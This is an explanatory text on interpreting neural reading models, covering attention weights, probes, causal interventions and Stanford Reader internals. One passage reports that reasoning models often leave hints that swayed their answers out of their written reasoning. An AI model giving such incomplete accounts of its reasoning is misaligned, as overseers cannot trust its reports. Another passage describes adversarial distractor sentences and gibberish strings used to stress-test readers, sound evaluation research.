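The steps of a network have no names. Thayaparan and colleagues describe one kind of explanation as a program of basic operations that produces the answer when it runs. A network's arithmetic is almost such a program, but its basic operations are multiplications rather than steps that mean something to a person. Chen and colleagues also built a conventional classifier for the same questions, using eight features that could be described plainly, such as how often a name occurs in the passage. They could measure how much a feature contributed by removing it, and without the one for matching neighbouring words, accuracy on the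 development questions fell from 67.1% to 60.5%. The neural reader has no such list of features, but it answered more of the test questions correctly, 72.7% against 67.9%. Most of its advantage came from questions that paraphrase the passage. In a sample of 100 questions, it got 39 of the 41 paraphrases right and the classifier got 32. Paraphrases take too many forms for a short list of named features to cover, which helps explain why researchers accepted a less readable model.

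A single fact can also be spread over many numbers. The last three lines of the Stanford Reader do not require any one number to have a meaning, because every score stays the same if we rotate every h_t and e(a) by the same angle and adjust W to match. For example, rotating the toy's vectors by 45 degrees turns o into (0.56, 0.18) and e(Ben) into (0.64, 0.35). Ben still scores 0.42, although every number in the calculation has changed. Whatever o contains about Ben therefore lies in a direction, which may involve all of its numbers. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for separate predicate and entity parts in h_t, because those parts need not correspond to particular numbers.

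Conversely, one number can help represent many facts. In two dimensions, three facts could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the hidden vector is (−0.5, 0.87), comparing it with each direction gives about 1 for the second fact and −0.5 for the other two, which identifies the second fact as the one present. The first number alone, −0.5, fits the second and third facts equally well. If both of those facts are present, comparing the vector with either of their directions gives only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when facts seldom occur together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn it when they have to store more features than they have numbers and few features occur at once.

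Something similar seems to happen in the Stanford Reader. The CNN data uses about 550 entity markers, and keeping them perfectly separate would take at least 550 numbers per vector, but Chen and colleagues used 128. Wang and colleagues point out that small overlaps are enough in practice. In Onishi's measurements, the inner product of two different markers' vectors averaged 25.6, against 169 for a marker's vector with itself. This corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, compared with 90 for perfectly separate vectors.

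Finally, training set the weights, so there is no author who could explain why each was chosen. Chen and colleagues started from random values for most of the network. Training then went through 380,298 questions up to 30 times, changing the weights a little after every 32 questions to make the correct answers more probable. A trained weight is justified only statistically, as QUARC's points would have been if they had been tuned. Together with all the other weights, it helped on the training questions. Different random starting values lead to different weights, so a person who worked out what one weight did in one network would have to start again with the next. When Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions of five networks with different starting values, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 77.6%, which means that the five did not all make the same mistakes.

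### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights look more like an explanation than any other numbers in the record. Each word has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often displayed them as a heat map, with the highest-weighted words in the darkest colour, and readers took those words to be the reason for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on text classification, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on question answering, including the CNN questions. Most of their models were recurrent networks with an attention layer, much like the Stanford Reader. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and how much the output changed when they left the word out.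 They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On CNN it averaged 0.24 for gradients and 0.20 for leaving words out. On one set of simple invented stories it was about zero.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden vectors fixed. In one test they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the typical change in the output. In another they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost the same. In both tests, they could often change the weights without much effect on the output. For a negative film review, the model's original weights emphasized "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. They concluded that a heat map should not be used to show which words were responsible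 for an output. In the toy reader, too, Ben still wins, by 0.23 to 0.13, if all twelve words get equal weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as independent of the model. In a trained model, the attention layer computes them from the hidden vectors, and the layers learn to work together. Replacing the weights separately for each text shows that other weights would have given the same output, but not that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be one explanation without being the only one.

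Their experiments covered six of the classification datasets. They first forced the model to give every word equal weight. On two sets of news texts this made almost no difference, with F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942, so attention could not explain much there. Next they trained eight models from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights normally vary. On one medical dataset, the weights for patients without diabetes varied so much between runs that the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found no longer seemed remarkable.

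In the third experiment, a simpler model that processes each word separately used the attention weights from a trained recurrent model. If those weights were arbitrary, they should not help. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights. On the diabetes data, the three scores were 0.404, 0.699 and 0.753.

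Lastly, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. When they gave these weights to the simpler model, its score fell to 0.700 on film reviews but held up at 0.932 on the anemia data. They concluded that trained attention weights do contain information about which words matter. They also accepted that the alternative weights are a reason for anyone looking for the one true, faithful account of a prediction to be cautious.

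The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a set of weights can contain useful information about the words and still not show what produced an output. For machine reading, the evidence comes almost entirely from Jain and Wallace, because Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering to later work. They did note that the CNN questions were an exception in the shuffling test, where changing the weights made a considerable difference. The attention weights in those models therefore mattered to the answer, but they agreed poorly with the effect of removing words. A likely reason is that α_t is the weight of h_t, which contains information from other words in the passage. A large weight at "lives" may be due as much to "Ben" or "Rome" as to "lives" itself.

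Later work proposed several ways to make attention a better explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed words to see how soon the model's decision changed, and found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient predicted the important words better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova asked why anyone should try to make attention faithful when other measures of word importance already exist. Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so for legal cases, and checks the explanations by removing the highest-weighted sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

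In a transformer, a word can influence the answer even when the attention heads that seem most relevant hardly attend to it. Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence, such as "Computers are useful", before questions such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured the score the model gave to the right answer. Middle-layer heads that normally attend to the answer in a helpful passage attended little to the irrelevant text. Blocking all direct attention from the last position to that text in the middle layers raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17. But replacing the outputs of those layers' heads at the last position with their outputs from a run without the sentence recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in score. Much of the influence therefore reached these heads indirectly, through vectors that earlier layers had changed, so an attention heat map of the middle layers would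 not have shown it.

### Explanations that models write

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text resembles a readable trace, which networks otherwise lack, but the model produces it by the same arithmetic as the answer, and it may leave out something that affected the result. Researchers at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about two-fifths of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. The test also counts only the influences that researchers planted, so it can't give an overall rate of omission.

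A model's written reasoning does reveal some of the influences on its answer. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason about images generally mentioned distracting details more often than the models they were based on, including when their answers were wrong. They often treated the irrelevant detail as evidence. When a model's reasoning relies on a distracting detail, that detail is a good place to start looking for the cause of a mistake, but a detail the reasoning doesn't mention may still have affected the answer.

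### Distracting sentences

Researchers can also study how a system reads by changing the passage and checking how the answer changes. This is especially useful when the questions are easy to match to a sentence. Of the 100 CNN questions that Chen and colleagues examined by hand, 54 repeated or paraphrased a single sentence of the passage, and only 2 required several sentences.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. They tested systems on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To make each distractor, a program changed the names, numbers and some other words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that conflicted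 with the correct answer. For question A, the method might produce "Jeff Dean lives in Milan." The answer is still Ben, and few people would be confused.

Sixteen published systems averaged an F1 score of 75.4 on the original passages and 36.4 with the distractors. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl, but switched to Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added a sentence about Dean's jersey number in the "Champ Bowl". The 36.4 average is somewhat harsh, because the researchers tried up to five distractors on each question and counted the most damaging one. With one distractor chosen at random, the systems averaged about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. In a further test on four of the systems, a program assembled ten-word strings, mostly gibberish, to do as much damage as possible, and the average fell below 7.

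Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability, meaning that the systems failed to react to changes that altered the meaning. Without the distractor, a system that had understood the sentence about John Elway and one that had merely matched some words could give the same correct answer. Jia and Liang had to test the neural systems to find out how a distractor would affect them, whereas QUARC's trace is enough to predict the effect. "Jeff Dean lives in Milan" would get 16 points for question A if QUARC's lists recognized the name, and Ben's sentence would still win with 19.

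Distractors can still affect the language models that have since replaced these readers. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) found that short, coherent additions to a question could mislead even the most advanced models of the time. Further training helped more than changing the prompt, which made little difference. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models that write out their reasoning became less accurate as the distractors grew more similar to the question. Their reasoning also became longer, apparently because they were checking useless material.

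Kukreja and colleagues looked inside five open models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B, to find out where the interference arises. They identified about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, that both attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the correct answer. Preventing these heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. Most of the drop in the heads' support for the correct answer came from a weaker contribution from the question itself, though the heads also promoted words related to the distractor. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results do not show how much an irrelevant sentence affects the strongest current systems.

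## How to test a claim about what a network represents

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model, while reading about Ann and Ben, has a vector that stores who lives in Rome. The claim could be wrong in several ways, and it takes four questions to check for them:

1. Is the information in the vectors?
2. Does the network use it?
3. How much of the network's behaviour does the account predict?
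4. Does the account hold for sentences other than the ones that suggested it?

An entity-and-relation account would need good answers to all four questions to be the readable and faithful explanation Onishi hoped for.

### Is the information in the vectors?

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many sentences, save the hidden vector h for each word, and label each vector with the fact they are looking for. The simplest probe is linear and computes softmax(Ah + b). Training adjusts only A and b, not the network. Researchers then measure how often the probe predicts the right label on sentences it wasn't trained on. A stronger probe adds one or more layers between the vector and the label.

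A strong probe can learn the task by itself. If Ben lives in Rome in every training passage, the probe can learn to answer "Rome" whenever it gets a vector for the word "Ben", even if the network never connected the two.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorizing the tag of each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

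| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 numbers | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden numbers beat the linear one by only a tenth of a point on parts of speech but was far better at memorizing random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to recognize.

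*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task. Pure memorizing is then the best strategy, which makes the control a poor match for the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74.48% of the random tags right. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the vectors, so anything a probe has to memorize makes the encoding longer. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). For a claim about where Ben lives, a more direct precaution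 is to give Ben a different city in different passages, so that memorizing names doesn't help.

### Does the network use it?

A probe can successfully detect information that the network doesn't use. For example, suppose a toy reader answers "Who lives in Rome?" from a vector of two numbers. The first number is 1 if Ben lives in Rome and −1 if Ann does. The second is 1 if the passage names Ben last and −1 if it names Ann last. The reader multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 1, adds the results, and answers "Ben" if the total is positive and "Ann" if it is negative.

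| Passage | Vector | Probe on the first number | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. | (1, 1) | Ben | Ben |
| 2. Ben lives in Paris. Ann lives in Rome. | (−1, −1) | Ann | Ann |
| 3. Ben lives in Rome. Ann lives in Paris. | (1, −1) | Ben | Ann |
| 4. Ann lives in Rome. Ben lives in Paris. | (−1, 1) | Ann | Ben |

The probe is right about every passage, but the reader just returns the last person named, so it gets passages 3 and 4 wrong. A researcher who had only passages like 1 and 2 would see both answer correctly every time, and could easily conclude that the reader uses the information the probe found.

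An interchange intervention shows that it doesn't. With passage 1 as the base and passage 2 as the source, it goes as follows:

1. Run the reader on the source and save the first number, −1.
2. Run it on the base until it has computed the vector (1, 1).
3. Replace the first number with the saved one, which gives (−1, 1).
4. Let the reader finish. The total is 1, so it still answers "Ben".

Copying the second number instead gives (1, −1), and the answer changes to "Ann".

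The choice of source passage matters too. Copying the whole vector from passage 2 also changes the answer to "Ann", but this result fits two theories equally well: that the reader uses the vector to determine who lives in Rome, or that it uses the vector to determine who came last. Passage 4 separates the theories because Ann lives in Rome but Ben comes last. Copying its whole vector leaves the answer at "Ben".

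In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

### How much of the behaviour does the account predict?

One successful intervention shows that a vector matters, but an explanation should also predict what happens in other cases. To test this, Geiger and colleagues write down a small algorithm that might describe the network, align each of the algorithm's variables with a part of the network, and then make the same interventions on both.

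Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two, stores the sum, and then adds the third. To test whether the network stores this sum at a location L, a researcher runs it on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, replacing the base run's stored sum with the one from the source run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network does store the sum at L, copying the contents of L from the source run into the base run should also make the network output 12. An output of 6 would mean that the copy had no effect, and 15 would suggest that L holds the total of all three numbers.

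If the algorithm and the network agree for every pair of inputs, and the part aligned with the third number passes the same test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely agree perfectly with the algorithm, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interventions where the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

The method also works for question B, "In which city does the cat's owner live?" A possible algorithm finds the owner first and then looks up the owner's city. The base is the usual passage, and the source could be "Ann lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Milan. She keeps a cat." Setting the owner to Ann makes the algorithm answer "Paris" for the base passage. If copying the suspected owner vector makes the network also answer "Paris", this supports the account. If the network answers "Oslo", the vector probably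 carries the source's final answer rather than the owner. If it answers "Rome", the copy had no effect.

The percentage can overstate how well the network matches the algorithm. With only two possible answers, guessing agrees with the algorithm about half the time. An intervention that does nothing also counts as agreement whenever the algorithm's answer was not supposed to change.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on sentence pairs built from phrases such as "every baker" and "no bread". A model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A model based on BERT, a transformer from 2018, got 88% right, and a recurrent network got 46%. The researchers compared both with an algorithm that works out how matching phrases are related and combines the results. They found that the BERT model partly followed this algorithm, but found no sign that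 the recurrent network did.

These experiments copied whole vectors, but a variable may lie in a direction that involves many numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search. The method rotates the base and source vectors, swaps some of the rotated numbers, rotates the result back, and lets the network continue. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible. Because the rotation is learned, the test has the same kind of difficulty as a strong probe.

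### Effects through unused pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention along a direction can succeed by a route the network does not normally use. If v is a direction of length 1, the intervention changes the base vector to:

```
h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v
```

Their toy network turns an input x into the vector (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1), so it returns x. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but has a weight of 0, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

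With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, intervening along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves the third number unchanged. The base vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third number from the source would have given the same output. But the intervention along v gives 5 only because it sets the second number to 2, a value it never has in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence about Mary and John at a shop that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and it has to supply "Mary". It relies partly on which of the two names came first. Kevin Wang and others had traced this signal through the model and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each position separately). Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search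 to find a direction there that seemed to carry the signal. Intervening along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, whereas replacing everything in the MLP raised the preference by 8%.

The MLP holds 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to. This direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same removal. They accept this second direction as faithful.

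Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that had developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks store information. They point out that the toy network's third number, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also fails the removal test. They calculate that intervening along what is left of that number's direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

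The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. The formula requires stretching it back to length 1, which gives 5 again. But the suspicious direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) then also gives 5, because the removal leaves the same direction in both cases. The test therefore cannot tell good directions from bad ones in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden vector can make the suspicious direction the genuine one. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

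Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues would rather measure how much the model's preference for the right name changes, since several components may each supply part of a signal. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same.

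Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues on most of the measurements. When Wu's group repeated the search, it got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. If the aim is a faithful explanation, Makelov and colleagues' worry seems justified, because a pathway that is inactive in normal runs cannot explain a normal answer. A claim based on an intervention therefore needs some evidence that the network uses the same pathway in normal runs.

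### When any algorithm fits

A rotation is a fairly simple way to align an algorithm with a network, and the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's vector, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

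- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different vectors, in every layer.
- Every layer has some vector that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network's parts can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for most language models, but they mention settings where the second or third fails. The adding network helps show why the assumptions are enough. Every input has its own vector, so a sufficiently complicated function can identify the vectors for 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. When the algorithm requires 12, the function can supply a vector that makes the network output 12, even if the network never stored the sum of two numbers anywhere. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

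Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models with between 31 million and 410 million learned numbers, on the task with the two names. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. A complicated alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task and do not even satisfy the fifth assumption. With a linear alignment, the largest model came close to 100% only once it was fully trained, and the score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

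Restricting the alignment to linear functions therefore makes a high score more informative, but the restriction needs justification because it assumes that networks store information in directions, and researchers have found exceptions. Sutter and colleagues add that a linear alignment sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear alignment may have learned some of the task. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a sensible check. If the score is just as high, it is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

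Other restrictions concern the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) assumes that many of a system's small parts do similar work, so a few underlying factors can summarize them. Under that assumption, it proves that an existing search method recovers a causal abstraction without anyone proposing an algorithm first. The guarantee holds only for systems with this structure, and the paper's trial on a trained network used arithmetic rather than text.

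### Several accounts of one network

Simple alignments do not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every possible explanation of a certain kind. Even when each variable had to match a particular group of units, two different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, and each fitted in several places. When the researchers started from the network's parts instead, they also found many sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour exactly, each with several possible interpretations.

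Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any account that lets them do so. It matters more for a faithful explanation, because incompatible accounts give different steps leading to the answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It also criticizes the formal definition for being all or nothing, which leaves no room for an account that is partly right.

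Two networks can also behave alike but work differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked in each network for the smallest group of hidden units that could transfer the answer from one input to another more than 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

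They found similar differences on the task with the two names. GPT-2 Small needs three attention heads to pass the 90% mark. In each of five models with the same design but different random starting values, exactly one pair of the 144 heads is enough. The smallest sufficient set can therefore be unique within one model, but knowing which heads are in it does not tell us what they compute. A finding about one model also may not hold for another, even if both do the task almost perfectly.

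### Does the account hold for new sentences?

A method that learns from examples may fit only those examples. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer. They want researchers to train on many examples and test on different ones.

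Sutter and colleagues' complicated alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. A test with new names can therefore expose an alignment that has memorized its material, even when its score on new sentences looks perfect.

Testing on too few prompts also causes errors. Researchers often try several groups of heads on one batch of prompts and accept a group if its success rate is above some threshold. A study by He and colleagues examined false claims where the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, and found that this practice accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their alternative is to keep intervening on new prompts until the evidence is strong enough to limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. In seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion learned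 numbers, this method confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no pair of heads was enough took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

This controls for chance only within the kind of prompt sampled. A thousand passages with the same sentence order as passages 1 and 2 would not reveal that the toy reader returns the last person named, even if the names and cities varied widely. A test of a real reader should also vary the sentence order and wording, and add distractors such as "Jeff Dean lives in Milan."

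## Predicate and entity parts in the vectors of early neural readers

Onishi's proposal about entities and relations came from an analysis of the Stanford Reader, the small network that picks a missing name by averaging its hidden vectors. In *Emergent Logical Structure in Vector Representations of Neural Readers*, Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016) argued that each of these vectors has two parts. At the word "Ben", one part would represent what the passage states about Ben, such as that he lives in Rome. The other would only point to Ben, without describing him. Nobody designed the network this way, so if the parts exist, training produced them. The version that Wang and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2017 has "predication" in its title instead of "logical", and Onishi's thesis repeats the argument with some more measurements.

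### Names as arbitrary markers

The argument depends on the arbitrary markers that replace names in the training data. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built more than a million questions from the bullet points that accompany about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. If the names stayed in, some answers would be easy to guess. For example, a program that has seen enough Daily Mail headlines will complete the newspaper's "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer".

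To make the markers, Hermann and colleagues ran a coreference program and gave all the mentions of an entity the same marker, so "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" both become "ent212". They then shuffled the markers at random every time the reader loaded the article. One article begins "the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212 will not press charges". The question is which producer will not press charges against ent212, and the answer is ent193. The next time the reader loads this article, ent212 could stand for the BBC. A marker therefore has no lasting meaning and shows only which mentions belong together.

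Chen and colleagues pointed out that this makes the task somewhat artificial. The coreference program resolves much of the coreference for the reader, but its mistakes hurt the reader's performance. In an article about a new novel, for instance, the program gave an official in the story a marker but did not link it to "the character" in the next sentence. Pronouns such as "he" and "his" also remain in the Clarkson article, so the reader must still resolve some coreference itself.

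### A pointer and a predicate

Wang and colleagues inferred the two parts from the shuffling. To give the right answer, the reader has to carry a marker unchanged from the passage to the output. To find the right position, it has to compare what the passage states there with the question, and the result should be the same whichever marker the entity happens to have. In the notation of Onishi's thesis:

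```
h_t  = [ s(Φ_t), s(c_t) ]
h_q  = [ s(Ψ),   0      ]
e(c) = [ 0,      s(c)   ]
```

Φ_t is the predicate that the passage applies at position t, and c_t is the entity it applies to. Ψ is the predicate in the question, which for question A is "lives in Rome". s is the vector the network has learned for each of these, and the brackets join two lists of numbers end to end. The question vector has no pointer, because the reader has to find the entity, and the candidate's vector e(c) has no predicate.

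Without W and the softmax, the Stanford Reader scores a candidate by multiplying two products at each position and adding up the results. The zeros then remove half of each product:

```
score(c) = Σ_t ( h_t · h_q ) ( h_t · e(c) )
         = Σ_t ( s(Φ_t) · s(Ψ) ) ( s(c_t) · s(c) )
```

The left product measures how well the predicate at position t matches the question, and the right product measures whether that position is about candidate c. A position adds much to Ben's score only if it is about Ben and its predicate matches the question.

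For question A, let each vector have five numbers, three for predicates and two for pointers. The cities keep their names here, and "He" already points to Ben. The question vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), since anyone who lives in Rome lives in a city. The candidate vectors are e(Ann) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and e(Ben) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). For brevity, the table covers only the three words that refer to people.

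| Word | Lives in a city | Lives in Rome | Keeps a cat | Ann | Ben | h_t · h_q | α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.665 |
| He | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |

With the softmax restored, the weighted average o is (0.910, 0.665, 0.090, 0.245, 0.755), so Ann scores 0.245 and Ben scores 0.755. We can explain the answer from these numbers, which we could not do with the earlier toy reader's numbers. Ben scores higher because his position fits both parts of the question, while Ann's fits only one.

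The pointer at "He" matters more if the question is "Who keeps a cat?" Ben then scores 0.788 and the other candidate 0.212. Without the pointer, both would score 0.212, because the reader would find the right predicate but could not link it to a person.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a test for whether a predicate implies the one in the question. A predicate passes if its product with the question vector is at least the sum of the question vector's numbers. Here that sum is 2, so Ben passes and Ann fails. The test is exact only if each predicate has its own number, set to 0 or 1, but Wang and colleagues expect a real network to have fewer numbers than predicates.

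### Why two kinds of reader agree

The pointers could also explain why the Stanford Reader did as well as readers with a rather different design. The Attention Sum Reader, which Rudolf Kadlec and colleagues published in 2016, has no vectors for the candidates. It needs a list of the positions where each candidate occurs, so that it can add up the attention weights there and pick the candidate with the largest total. The Stanford Reader got 72.7% of the CNN test questions right, against 69.5% for the Attention Sum Reader and 73.8% for a more elaborate relative, the Gated-Attention Reader. It did so without such a list, and while blending all the hidden vectors into one average, which might seem to lose the information about where each candidate occurred.

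Suppose that e(a) · h_t equals some constant k wherever marker a occurs and 0 everywhere else. Then:

```
e(a) · o = e(a) · Σ_t α_t h_t
         = Σ_t α_t ( e(a) · h_t )
         = k × (the sum of α_t over the positions where a occurs)
```

Since k is the same for every candidate, the Stanford Reader picks the candidate with the largest total attention, as the Attention Sum Reader does. In the example above, k is 1, and Ben's score of 0.755 is the sum of the weights at "Ben" and "He". Chen and colleagues had already removed a layer between o and the answer without losing accuracy. They believed the reader only needed to return the entity that received the most attention.

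The shuffling is a reason to expect a single k. If k were larger for ent212 than for the other markers, the reader would favour ent212 whether it stood for Clarkson or the BBC, which would not help it answer correctly.

A trained network need not store the predicate and the pointer in separate coordinates, since rotating the vectors leaves every score unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore write H = S ⊕ E, where H is the space of hidden vectors, S contains the predicates and E contains the pointers. Every hidden vector is the sum of one vector from S and one from E, and these two are always at right angles. They tested whether the inner products matched this structure and did not look for particular coordinates.

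### Measurements on the Stanford Reader

If the account is right, e(a) · h_t should be large where a occurs and close to zero elsewhere. The question vector should also be at right angles to every pointer, so that adding a pointer to a hidden vector doesn't change how well that vector matches the question. The table gives the results for the CNN development questions. A cosine of 1 means two vectors have the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

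| Quantity | Where | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(a) · h_t | Where a occurs | 10.66 | 2.26 |
| e(a) · h_t | One word before or after a | 2.32 | 1.79 |
| e(a) · h_t | Where a does not occur | −0.57 | 1.59 |
| Cosine of h_q and h_t | Wherever any marker occurs | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Cosine of h_q and e(a) | All markers | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The results for the pointers are convincing. The averages of 10.66 and −0.57 are about seven standard deviations apart. One word away, the value drops to 2.32, so the pointer is mostly confined to the mention itself. The test questions, from articles published a month later, gave almost the same averages, 10.70 and −0.58.

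The value elsewhere is −0.57 rather than 0, but if every product equalled its average, the candidates would still rank in order of total attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so each candidate's score would be 11.23 times its total attention, minus 0.57. The spread around the averages could still change the result when two candidates have similar totals. If the totals differ by 0.05, the scores differ by only about 0.56, and the standard deviation of a single product is about 1.5. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the two rules choose the same answer, which would have been the most direct check.

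They also showed the attention weights of three readers on a randomly chosen article. Nearly all the weight was on markers, whereas the largest weights in the earlier toy reader were on "lives".

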